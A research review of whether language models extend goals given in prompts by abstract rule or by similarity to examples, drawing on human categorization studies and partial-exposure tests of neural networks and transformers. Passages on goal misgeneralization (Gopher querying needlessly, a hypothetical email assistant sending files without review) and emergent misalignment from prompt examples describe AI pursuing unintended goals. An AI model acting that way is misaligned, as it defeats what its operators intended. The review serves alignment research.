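# Do language models adopt goals given in context by abstract rule or by similarity to examples?

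## Goals given in context and two ways of extending them

People usually give a language model a goal by describing it or showing a few worked examples. The model then has to act in situations that neither the description nor the examples covered. It may extend the goal by applying an abstract rule or by relying on the new situation's similarity to familiar ones. Psychologists have studied this difference in people for decades, and machine-learning researchers have more recently adapted the psychologists' experiments for neural networks.

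Suppose an assistant handles a company's email, and its prompt contains earlier messages, each with the right response. Some came from inside the company, with and without attachments, and the assistant answered them all. One came from outside without an attachment, and the assistant escalated it to a human. Now an outside message arrives with an attachment. Does the assistant answer it or escalate it?

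The examples don't settle whether to escalate the new message, though many people will want to because the sender seems to be what matters. The company may want a human to see everything that strangers send. Or it may require outside customers to attach an order form, which the assistant can process by itself, and need a human only to chase the customers who forgot it. Both policies fit every message in the prompt but lead to different decisions on the new one. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) makes the general point that data always underdetermine decisions about unseen cases. Those decisions therefore also depend on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. Nobody wrote down that bias for a language model, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

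### Context, weights, instructions and demonstrations

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to follow requests and behave like an assistant. The weights no longer change in ordinary use, but the context does. The context is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It consists of the developer's prompt, the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and any documents the user has pasted in.

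Information can therefore affect a model's behaviour through its context or through its weights. The email assistant's examples are in its context. If the company had instead trained the model on ten thousand answered and escalated messages, those messages would have changed its weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on similar classification problems by each route and found that they generalized differently.

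A goal can be given in context through an instruction or through demonstrations. An instruction states a goal or task in words, such as "escalate all mail from outside the company". A demonstration is a worked example of the wanted behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate both with translation. A user can write "Translate English to French", or show that "hello" becomes "bonjour" and "thank you" becomes "merci", then leave "goodbye" for the model to complete. Researchers had mostly studied in-context learning as learning from examples like these. Lampinen and colleagues extend the term to instructions, because in both cases earlier text improves the model's later predictions.

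They also distinguish between what a model learns in context, how the context presents it, and how flexibly the model applies it afterwards. A model that learns a function from whole-number examples might or might not apply it correctly to fractions, and the same would be true if the function had been described in words.

### Goals, and how they go wrong

In this report, a system's goal is what its behaviour consistently works toward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

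A model can therefore have several goals at once. The email assistant's behaviour on the known messages fits "escalate outside mail" and "escalate outside mail that lacks an attachment" equally well. Only its behaviour on a new message can distinguish them.

A case is out of distribution to the degree that it differs from the cases the model saw in training or in its context. The new email is mildly out of distribution, because the examples include emails from outside senders and emails with attachments, but none with both. A court summons would be further out of distribution.

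Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model whose behaviour fitted the intended goal in known situations competently pursues an unintended goal in new ones. Shah and colleagues also require that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. The assistant has misgeneralized the goal if it answers the outside message with a courteous, accurate reply and sends a stranger the file they asked for, when the company wanted a human to look first. A gibberish reply would be a malfunction instead, because it isn't competent.

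Shah and colleagues produced a small case of this using only a prompt. They gave Gopher, an older DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer has to ask the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. For an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the goal it pursued as querying the user at least once before answering.

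Gopher took something more general than a literal pattern from the examples, because copying would have produced two questions every time and Gopher adjusted the number. It could have asked "What's 6?" because it had adopted the rule "always ask first", which fits all ten dialogues, or because it was strongly drawn to resemble those dialogues, which all begin with a question. Shah and colleagues did not design the test to separate these explanations. They also say their framework cannot predict which of the fitting goals a model will end up with. They expect inductive biases to make one goal much more likely than the others, and they call for a better understanding of those biases.

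### Source and mode of extension

A preference for rules or for similarity is one such bias. Dasgupta and colleagues take the definitions of both from psychology. In rule-based generalization, a learner decides a new case by the few features that suffice to explain the known cases, and ignores the rest. In exemplar-based generalization, it decides by the new case's overall similarity to known cases, using many or all of their features. For the email assistant, the shortest rule that fits is based on the sender, and following it means escalating. Similarity to the known cases gives some support both for and against escalating. The two kinds of generalization are the ends of a continuum, and a learner's position on it depends on how many features it uses.

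Neither definition depends on where the goal came from. A model can get a goal from an instruction or from demonstrations, and in either case it can extend the goal by rule or by similarity, which makes four combinations.

| | Extended by rule | Extended by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal from an instruction** | The prompt reads "escalate outside mail", and the assistant escalates every outside message, even an odd one such as a calendar invitation. | The prompt reads the same, but the assistant escalates only what looks like a typical stranger's letter and answers a supplier's chatty note. |
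| **Goal from demonstrations** | The assistant infers from the examples that only the sender matters, and escalates the outside message with the attachment. | The assistant compares the new message with the old ones and answers it if the attachment makes it look most like those it answered. |

A model can follow its examples without being exemplar-based, or follow its instructions without being rule-based.

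Language models can infer a rule from examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong with them. A player who sees 10 might accept other multiples of 5, following a rule, or 9 and 11, because they are close. People did both. OpenAI's GPT-o1-mini relied heavily on mathematical rules, and the best-fitting statistical model gave it a rule bias of 1, the maximum, compared with 0.9 for people. Its goal, to sort numbers the way the examples go together, came from examples, and it extended that goal mostly by rule, though it hardly generalized at all from a single example. This is one model on one task, and rules may be easier to find for numbers than for emails. Chan and colleagues found something similar using invented words as labels.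 When generalizing from examples in its context, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, whereas one with 1 billion went almost purely by similarity.

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that narrow examples in the prompt made models misbehave broadly. With 16 examples, the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 24%, depending on the model and the subject, and the effect appeared with as few as two examples. This is evidence against the idea that models find the closest example and copy it. It doesn't prove that they follow a rule in the strict sense, because a broad change in behaviour can depend on many features.

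The other inference fails because a model given an instruction must still work out which cases it covers. "Escalate outside mail" has the form of a rule, but it leaves unclear whether mail counts as outside when it comes from a contractor with a company address, or when a colleague forwards a customer's complaint. A model might settle such cases by the one feature that the instruction names, or by how closely the message resembles the outside mail it saw in training. If it relies on resemblance, its generalization is exemplar-based even though the prompt contains a written rule. The experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Bazigaran and Sohn don't bear on this possibility, because in both the concept came from examples.

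### What hangs on the answer

Anyone who writes a prompt assumes something about how the model will extend it, and the companies that sell language models build such assumptions into their advice. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide compares a developer's messages to a function definition and a user's messages to the function's arguments. A function applies the same rule to every argument, so a developer who takes the comparison literally will expect an instruction about outside mail to hold for the message with the attachment and for any that arrive later.

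Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, advises developers to vary their examples enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". It also recommends giving reasons for instructions. For example, instead of just banning ellipses, a developer would explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic says Claude can generalize from the explanation. If so, it should also avoid other marks the engine can't pronounce, which a ban on ellipses alone wouldn't cover.

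How to fix a bad prompt depends on how the model generalizes. If it extends examples by similarity, the developer needs an example near every kind of case that matters, including outside messages with attachments. If it extends them by rule, a handful may be enough, provided they exclude the wrong rules, and fifty more of the same kind add little. Rule-based generalization is not necessarily safer. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an exemplar-based learner does worse when its data lack some combinations of features, but that a rule-based learner can overgeneralize when there are many rare exceptions. For example, a strict rule about senders would send every automatic delivery notice to a human.

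Prompts also contain mistakes. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that a single demonstration with a corrupted rule substantially lowers performance on tasks where the model must infer the underlying pattern. So one wrongly escalated message among the email assistant's examples could matter a good deal. A developer also can't count on a written instruction to override bad examples. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction that conflicted with the pattern in a run of earlier replies. When the task was to repeat one fixed answer, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models.

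Evidence on how models extend goals comes from several kinds of study, which have different weaknesses. Experiments on human categorization supply the concepts and the test designs, but their subjects are people. Researchers who train small networks from scratch control everything the network sees, but these networks are far simpler than a commercial assistant. Behavioural tests of large models use more realistic systems but give researchers less control over what the model has already learned. Chan and colleagues, for example, could not assume that their 70-billion-parameter model treated colour words and shape words alike, so they needed a separate control condition to measure its preference. Studies of model internals look for the mechanism that produces an answer, which may help where a rule and a resemblance lead to the same output. Training experiments compare models that learned from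 examples with models that also learned the reasons behind them, so they test what a model learns in its weights rather than from its context.

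## Rules and remembered examples in human categorization

Psychologists came to distinguish rules from similarity by studying how people sort things into categories. Early experiments mostly used categories with a definition, such as red cards in one pile and green cards in the other, and examined how people worked out the definition. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday categories have no such definition. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and flying is typical of birds even though some birds can't fly. To explain how people recognize birds without a definition, some psychologists proposed that people compare new things with a prototype, a sort of average of the members they have met. Others proposed that people compare new things with particular members they remember.

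### Sorting by remembered examples

Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) proposes that people categorize new items using only remembered examples. In their context model, a new item calls to mind stored examples that resemble it, and the person answers with the category of whatever comes to mind. The probability of answering "A" is the item's summed similarity to the stored A examples, divided by its summed similarity to all the stored examples.

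The model computes similarity by multiplying together one factor for each feature. The factor is 1 if the two items match on that feature and between 0 and 1 if they don't, with more noticeable differences giving smaller factors. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many respects. People still don't classify it as a person, because the mismatch on being alive brings the product close to zero. If people added up the matches instead, the mannequin would get a high similarity score.

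Multiplication also gives very similar examples much more weight than moderately similar ones. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, an example that differs in one feature has a similarity of 0.3, and one that differs in two has a similarity of 0.09.

Medin and Schaffer's second experiment tested this against theories that add up the evidence from each feature, including prototype theory. They had 32 people learn to sort nine cards showing shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Coded with a 1 or a 0 for each feature, the cards in category A were 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and those in B were 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. Card 1110 differs from it in one feature, and 1010 differs in that feature and one more, so an additive theory can't predict that 1010 will be easier. But 1010 is one feature away from two other cards, both in A, while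 1110 is one feature away from one card in A and two in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the context model assigns 1010 to A 85% of the time and 1110 only 71%.

People did find 1010 easier. They made an average of 3.3 errors on it while learning, compared with 4.9 on 1110. They also did better on 1010 in a later test without feedback, but that difference was not statistically significant.

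This is evidence against adding up features, but weaker evidence that people store individual examples, because other theories can also explain it. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) report that their program explains the classic results, including Medin and Schaffer's, at least as well as the context model. The program sorts its inputs into a hierarchy of concepts and records how often each feature occurs in each concept.

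Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, extends the theory to features that vary by degree, such as size or angle. The similarity between a new item i and a stored example j is

s(i,j) = exp(−c Σ w_k |x_ik − x_jk|)

Here x_ik is the value of item i on feature k, so the part between the bars is how far apart the two items are on that feature. The attention weight w_k is the share of attention the feature gets, and the weights add up to 1. The constant c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. As in the context model, the probability of a category is its share of the total similarity:

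P(A given i) = Σ s(i,j) over the examples in A ÷ Σ s(i,j) over all examples

For features with only two values, the formula reduces to the context model, because each mismatch multiplies similarity by exp(−c w_k). With four equally weighted features (w_k = 0.25), a factor of 0.3 per mismatch corresponds to c of about 4.8.

The exponential comes from Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that it holds for generalization in both people and animals. Suppose a bird finds that a berry is edible. Similar berries are probably edible too, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range of edible berries is. A very similar berry falls within almost any range the bird might consider, while a rather different one falls within only the wide ranges. Shepard showed that averaging over the possible ranges makes the bird's expectation that a berry is edible fall roughly exponentially with distance from the first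 berry. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains that in exemplar models, the closest examples therefore largely determine the answer, but several close examples still count for more than one.

The attention weights let the same memories produce different answers in different tasks. If only size matters for a task, a person can attend to size, which makes items of different sizes seem less alike and items of different colours seem more alike. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky first measured how often people mistook 16 stimuli for one another. He used those confusions to work out how similar the stimuli seemed, and then predicted how people would sort them in four different category schemes. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention changed the similarities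 from one scheme to the next.

### Rule models and hybrids

Other results look more like rule use. In a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, people learned six ways of dividing eight objects into two groups. They learned most easily when a single feature determined the group, and had the most trouble when they had to memorize every object. One division depended on a combination of two features, neither of which was useful alone. For example, black triangles and white squares might go in one group and everything else in the other. People learned this division faster than those in which a single feature gave the right answer most of the time. A similarity model that weights every feature equally gets this order wrong.

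In 1994 Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed a rule model called RULEX ("rule plus exception"). A RULEX learner first looks for a single feature that sorts everything correctly. If there is none, it looks for a feature that works most of the time or for a combination of features, and it memorizes the exceptions. Because the search is partly random, two people who see the same examples can end up with different rules. RULEX therefore predicted how answers to new items would vary from person to person, as well as the group averages. The averages can be misleading, because people who each follow a different rule may together produce results that look as if everyone were judging by similarity.

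The suddenness of learning is also evidence for rules. Smith and Ell found that people learning a rule-based category improve suddenly, as though they had just discovered the rule, and that a wide range of existing learning models cannot reproduce these jumps.

Hybrid theories combine a rule process with another process. In COVIS, which Gregory Ashby and colleagues published in 1998, a verbal system uses working memory to test hypotheses that a person can put into words. It competes with a procedural system, which slowly learns to link regions of perceptual space to responses, much as people learn a motor skill. The procedural system doesn't store individual examples, so the distinction in COVIS differs slightly from the one between rules and exemplars.

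ATRIUM, a model published by Michael Erickson and John Kruschke in 1998, combines rules with exemplars. It has a module for each and learns which module to rely on for which items. Erickson and Kruschke had people learn categories in which most items followed a simple rule and a few frequent items were exceptions. They then tested people on items outside the range they had seen, and people usually followed the rule even on items closest to a known exception. Nosofsky and Mark Johansen replied in 2000 that exemplar models can reproduce several results of this sort if attention is flexible enough.

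### People who know the rule but follow the resemblance

In all of these experiments, people had to work out the categories for themselves. In an experiment published in 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks instead told participants the rule. Their experiment is the closest human parallel to a prompt with both an instruction and demonstrations.

The materials were drawings of imaginary animals that varied in five features. In one version of the rule, an animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it is a Digger. The length of the neck and tail doesn't matter. People practised the rule on eight animals and then sorted eight new ones, each identical to a practice animal except for its spots. This difference changed the category of some animals but not others. For example, an animal with six legs, a round body and no spots is a Digger,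 but the same animal with spots is a Builder.

People were slower, less accurate, or both when a new animal looked like a practice animal from a different category, even though they all knew a rule that classified every animal correctly.

In *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, a doctoral thesis on the same kind of task, Allen (1990) reports that people usually noticed an error right after making it, which suggests that they were still using the rule to check their answers. When they concentrated on accuracy, they took much longer, and resemblance still misled them. Fewer than half considered similarity to the old animals when asked afterwards what had caused their errors.

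Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, identify two problems with the original design. First, animals with all three Builder features or none of them are especially easy to sort, and all of these animals had a lookalike in the same category. Second, spots came last in the rule, so someone who checked the features in order could sort every animal with a helpful lookalike after two checks, but always needed a third for those with a misleading lookalike. People might therefore have had trouble with the misleading animals without remembering the practice ones at all.

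Thibaut and Gelaes removed both problems and ran the task with 24 students. The error rate was 10% for animals with a misleading lookalike and 6% for animals with a helpful one. Neither this difference nor the difference in response times was statistically significant.

In a second experiment, the new animals looked more like the practice ones. They differed in body shape instead of spots, a change that a separate group of raters found less noticeable. The effect returned much more strongly. Although the written rule stayed in view throughout, twenty students made errors on 45% of the animals with a misleading lookalike, compared with 3% of those with a helpful one. When they correctly sorted animals with misleading lookalikes, they took about 2.3 seconds instead of 1.6.

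The samples are small, but the second effect is too large to attribute to chance, and the practice animals showed no such difference. So whether similarity sways people who have a perfect rule depends heavily on how close the resemblance is. These students were given their goal as an instruction and extended it partly by similarity.

Most hybrid theories assume that people learn to rely on whichever process gives the right answers. That makes the effect of similarity hard to explain, because relying on the rule would have prevented every mistake. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* used a computer model that combined RULEX with an exemplar process to simulate an experiment by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, in which people also knew a perfect rule. The model could match people's behaviour when it got no feedback. With feedback, it learned to avoid the exemplar process, and the effect of similarity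 shrank. But people were still influenced by similarity even when the experimenters told them whether each answer was right.

### Going beyond what the examples resemble

People can also depart from similarity when no one has given them a rule. In 1989, Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. They tended to judge it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The law fixes the size of a quarter, while pizzas can be almost any size, so people's choice of category depended on what they knew about quarters and pizzas rather than on overall similarity.

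Wills explains in *Models of Categorization* that most formal models of categorization mainly describe how adults sort abstract visual forms when prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. This seriously limits how far the models apply to instructions about email, where nearly everything depends on prior knowledge.

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated Rips's study in 1994 and found that his result depended on asking people to think aloud. Participants who did so again gave category judgments that differed from their similarity judgments, but the two mostly agreed when participants didn't have to explain themselves.

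Learning a numerical relationship provides a cleaner test, because learners can be tested on values outside the range of the examples. Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel had people learn by trial and error how one quantity depended on another, using values from the middle of the scale, and then asked about values above and below. Someone who only recalled the answers to the nearest examples would give roughly the same answer for every value beyond the last one. The participants' answers instead followed the trend. In 1997, DeLosh and colleagues explained this with a model that combines the two modes. It retrieves the nearest examples from memory, then applies a simple rule by extending a straight line through them.

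Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, summarize later findings on such extrapolation. People are more accurate between known points than beyond them. They expect straight lines that rise and pass close to zero, and they tend to guess too low when they extrapolate.

These habits may reflect the relationships people usually encounter. Jagadish and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude-v2 to write about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the problems were linear, and most of those had a positive slope. A small neural network trained on them developed the same preferences as people, without a built-in straight-line rule. A learner can thus extrapolate as if it followed a rule only because that rule fit most of its past experience.

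### One continuum or two systems

Attention weights in exemplar models make it hard to distinguish rules from remembered examples, because a person who only compares items with remembered examples can answer as if following a rule. Suppose a person remembers four examples of A and four of B, and a single feature separates them perfectly. If all of the person's attention goes to that feature and the sensitivity parameter c is 5, each example that matches a new item on the feature has a similarity of 1, and each of the others has a similarity of exp(−5), or about 0.007. The matching category then gets 4 ÷ (4 + 4 × 0.007), or about 99%, of the total similarity, whatever the item's other features are.

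In 2005 Emmanuel Pothos argued that rules and similarity lie on a continuum rather than being two kinds of process. In his view, applying a rule is a similarity judgment that considers only a few of an object's properties, while a judgment of overall similarity considers many, with any number of cases in between. Dasgupta and colleagues adopted this continuum, and their partial exposure test, which withholds one combination of features, measures where a learner falls on it.

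Researchers who believe that rules and memory rely on separate systems have cited brain scans as evidence. In 2001 Andrea Patalano, Edward Smith and colleagues scanned people as they sorted imaginary animals much like Allen and Brooks's, some by applying a rule and others by remembering earlier animals. Applying the rule involved frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory and selective attention, while sorting from memory relied more on visual areas. Two systems would be expected to produce this difference, but a single system might produce a similar one, because checking several features against a rule takes more effort than recognizing a familiar animal.

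Michael Casale, Jessica Roeder and Gregory Ashby tested in 2012 whether people could apply what they had learned to stimuli that looked quite different. Some people learned categories that were easy to describe in words, and others learned categories that required combining two features in a way that is hard to put into words. The first group transferred their knowledge to the new stimuli almost perfectly, while the second showed no sign of transfer. COVIS had predicted this, since only its verbal system uses rules that can be applied to unfamiliar stimuli. But the result is weaker evidence against Pothos's view than it seems, because if the rule concerns one feature, an exemplar learner who attends only to that feature can also ignore the new stimuli's other differences.

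A rule about relationships is harder to imitate using similarity to remembered examples. In a 1998 experiment by David Shanks and Richard Darby, people learned which foods gave a patient an allergic reaction. Two foods each caused a reaction when eaten alone but not when eaten together. Another two were harmless alone but caused a reaction together. In both cases, the combination had the opposite effect to each food alone. People also learned that two further foods each caused a reaction alone, but they never saw the two combined. Someone judging by similarity should expect the combination to cause a reaction, because every remembered meal with either food did. The people who had learned the training cases best tended to predict no reaction, as the opposite-effect rule implies. Judging by similarity wouldn't lead to that answer even if they paid more attention to one food than the other.

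A defender of the continuum can reply that "has the opposite effect to its parts" is a feature on which meals can be similar. This rescues the theory, but if any relationship can count as a feature, almost any rule can be described as similarity, and we still need to explain how people notice the relationship.

Pothos and his critics differ partly because he describes what information a judgment uses, while their case for separate systems is about the mechanisms that produce it. Two systems working together could produce answers anywhere along his continuum. Knowing which features affect someone's answers may be enough to predict how they will treat a new case, but not when the case depends on a relationship that isn't among the obvious features.

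### What pushes people toward each mode

People are more likely to generalize by rule when they have attention to spare. *Effect of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization* reports two experiments that used Shanks and Darby's allergy task. People who could concentrate fully generalized by the "opposite" rule, while those doing a second mental task at the same time generalized by similarity. In the second experiment, with 148 students, distraction during learning had this effect, but distraction only during the test made little difference. This suggests that distraction keeps people from finding the rule rather than from applying it.

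People also fall back on resemblance when they have found no rule. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* interprets earlier results by Evan Livesey and Ian McLaren as showing that people generalized by the stimuli's physical features when they had not worked out how the stimuli were related, for example that one answer went with the larger of two. The study also proposes that people who know the rule might revert to physical features when it applies poorly to test items.

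Practice tends to make examples more important. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes how people learning a skill compute each answer at first, then start to remember the answers to problems they have seen before. One sign of this is that they do better on repeated problems than on new ones. Allen's thesis similarly concludes from the imaginary animals that, for some common kinds of material, examples may matter more with practice. Psychologists had often assumed that people rely on past examples only until they find a rule.

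Kovacs and Ashby (2022) studied what becomes automatic when people practise a rule. They found that it was probably a habit of making the same movement in response to stimuli with similar values on the relevant feature, rather than the abstract rule. An expert's quick answers may therefore match a rule on familiar cases even though the expert isn't applying it.

The form of the material also matters. In Allen's experiments, similarity to old animals had no effect when people read lists of features instead of looking at drawings. People don't need to see a whole animal for the effect to occur, though, because Thibaut and Gelaes obtained it with drawings they had cut into parts and scattered over the screen. They had found no effect in a preliminary experiment in which each part always appeared in the same place. They suspected that people had then learned where to look and ignored the irrelevant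 parts, whereas moving the parts around made people inspect all of them. If so, irrelevant features are more likely to sway people who can't avoid looking at them.

People have some control over how much they rely on examples. They were able to stop going by similarity when Allen changed the rule so that it conflicted with their past experience on nearly every animal, but they kept using similarity when it misled them only some of the time. Misleading animals also caused more trouble when most of the others on the test were familiar, because remembering the answer usually works in that situation. When the rule was imperfect, remembered examples helped people get the right answer.

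## Testing neural networks with held-out feature combinations

The email assistant from the opening example had seen three of the four combinations of sender and attachment, and had to decide how to handle the fourth. Dasgupta and colleagues used this kind of situation to test any system that sorts things into categories. The researcher controls which combinations of two features the system sees, then checks how it classifies a missing one. The test doesn't require looking inside the system or asking it to explain itself, so it suits neural networks as well as people.

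### Three ways to withhold a combination

Dasgupta and colleagues explain the test with coloured shapes that have made-up names. A green object is a "dax" and a purple one is a "fep", whatever its shape. Colour is the discriminant, the feature that decides the name, and shape is the distractor. In all three conditions, the learner must name a green circle, which it has never seen, and the correct answer is "dax". Only the training examples differ.

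| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner says | Exemplar-based learner says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | Dax | Either |

In the cue conflict condition, colour and shape explain the names equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner favours. Dasgupta and colleagues expect most people to say "fep", because people tend to name objects by shape. Both rule-based and exemplar-based learners can have this kind of feature-level bias.

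In the zero-shot condition, none of the examples are circles. A rule-based learner calls a green circle "dax" because of its colour, and an exemplar-based learner does the same because the green diamond is the only example that shares a feature with it. The condition is a baseline. A learner that fails it either hasn't learned about colour or can't handle an unfamiliar shape, so its answers under partial exposure would reveal little about whether it relies on rules or exemplars.

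Partial exposure adds a purple circle. A learner that favours the simplest explanation can infer that shape doesn't matter, because diamonds and circles are both "feps" when they are purple, and that the green circle is therefore a "dax". A learner that compares whole objects is as undecided as it was under cue conflict, because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

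Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures. Accuracy here means the share of held-out cases that the learner labels by the discriminant:

feature-level bias = cue conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = zero shot accuracy − partial exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to 0.5, when it always follows the discriminant. The propensity is 0 for a purely rule-based learner. An exemplar-based learner with no bias towards either feature would get nearly everything right in zero shot and about half right under partial exposure, giving a propensity of about 0.5. A learner would score much higher only if it were also biased towards the distractor.

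### The test worked through with a similarity model

The generalized context model, which sums similarity to remembered examples, can quantify the expected answers. The first feature is A or B, and the second is X or W. AX and AW have one label, BW has the other, and the learner must label BX. For the email assistant, A is an inside sender, B is an outside sender, X is a message with an attachment, and W is a message without one.

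Suppose one mismatch reduces similarity to 0.2 and two mismatches reduce it to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The table compares this learner with one that attends almost entirely to the first feature.

| Known example | Mismatch with BX | Similarity, equal attention | Similarity, attention on first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | First feature | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| AW | Both features | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| BW | Second feature | 0.2 | 0.8 |
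| **Share for BW's label** | | **0.2 ÷ 0.44 = 45%** | **0.8 ÷ 0.836 = 96%** |

With equal attention, the assistant would escalate the outside message with the attachment slightly less than half the time, because AW adds a little support for the other label.

If the learner sees BW twice, however, BW's label gets 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or about 62%. Researchers have a reason to repeat BW, since otherwise one label would be twice as common as the other. But with BW repeated, even a learner that only sums similarities will favour the rule's answer, so a score of 62% doesn't show a slight preference for rules.

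In the last column, a mismatch on the first feature reduces similarity to 0.02, while a mismatch on the second reduces it only to 0.8. In the model's formula, this means about 95% of attention is on the first feature. A learner could acquire such weights from the three examples, because the first feature always predicts the label and the second doesn't. It would then pick BW's label 96% of the time, much as if it followed the rule "decide by the first feature".

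The partial exposure test measures how strongly each feature affects the learner's answer. It doesn't show whether the learner reached that answer by comparing examples, so a "rule-based" result is weak evidence about the mechanism.

### Linear models, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measures on learners whose behaviour they could predict. They used four clusters of points on a plane, with horizontal position as the discriminant and vertical position as the distractor. Neither feature was easier to learn, so there was no feature-level bias.

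A linear model, which separates the two classes with a straight line, had a propensity of zero. Gaussian processes, which predict a point's label from its similarity to the training points, had a high propensity. Their propensity rose when the researchers made similarity fall off faster with distance, so that only close neighbours counted.

They then gave the linear model an extra feature, the product of the other two, which let it treat one combination as special and made it partly exemplar-based. A penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero removed this effect, while a milder penalty that only shrinks weights reduced it. This supports interpreting the propensity as a measure of how many features a learner uses.

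Neural networks fell between the linear models and the Gaussian processes. A network with a single layer of two hidden units was already partly exemplar-based, and wider ones were more so. Making a network deeper with the same number of units had little effect.

The next test used film reviews. The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. A small recurrent network scored 19.7% under cue conflict, a feature-level bias of −0.3. The word was much easier for it to learn than the sentiment. In the zero-shot condition it scored 84%, so it could judge reviews containing "film" when no training review had contained it. Under partial exposure it scored 30.1%, which gives a propensity of 0.54. Part of that value reflects the network's bias toward the word, but the network was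 more accurate than under cue conflict, so the extra examples had taught it something about sentiment.

For photographs of celebrities, the researchers used six pairs of attributes, such as being male and having blond hair. Networks appeared more exemplar-based the easier the distractor was to learn compared with the discriminant. But they remained somewhat exemplar-based even when the two were equally easy to learn, and their depth and width made no difference.

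The researchers trained a network to recognize men without showing it any blond men, who are rare in this dataset. It classified 75% of blond men correctly when its training set contained no blond people at all, but only 60% when the set included blond women. The photographs of blond women were correct and consistent with what the network needed to learn, but adding them lowered its accuracy on blond men, which would not have happened with a strictly rule-based learner.

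The networks might have learned a correlation, since the distractor correlates with the label at 0.58 under partial exposure but doesn't vary in zero shot. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of training examples with the same correlation, and accuracy rose almost to the zero shot level. This shows that the size of the correlation doesn't determine how a network generalizes. However, the new mixtures included some of the combination that partial exposure withholds, which made up a quarter of one class in the photograph experiment. The control therefore can't separate the effect of correlation from the effect of never seeing a combination.

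### Small transformers: weights and context

All of those networks learned the categories in their weights rather than from context. Chan and colleagues were the first to use the partial exposure test to compare learning in weights with learning from context in transformers.

The experiment used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial stimuli. Each stimulus was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, so neither feature was easier than the other. Each sequence contained 12 labeled stimuli, followed by a final one for the transformer to label.

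To test learning in weights, Chan and colleagues kept the labels of AX, AW and BW fixed throughout training and filled the context with unhelpful examples, so the transformers had to store the labels in their weights. When later given BX, the transformers generalized entirely by rule, assigning it BW's label every time in all ten training runs.

To test learning from context, Chan and colleagues first trained transformers on sequences that paired stimuli and labels afresh each time, so the transformers could answer only by using the examples in the sequence. The final stimulus always belonged to a class that appeared among those examples, so rules and similarity worked equally well and the training favoured neither. The researchers then tested the transformers on sequences with AX, AW and BW in the context and BX at the end. The transformers gave BX the two labels equally often, which Chan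 and colleagues interpret as fully exemplar-based behaviour.

Chan and colleagues added a third label, with its own examples, to rule out guessing, since a transformer that guessed would have chosen that label a third of the time. They also showed BW twice as often as the other stimuli to balance the labels. Repetition alone can shift a similarity learner's answers, but they found the same pattern without it.

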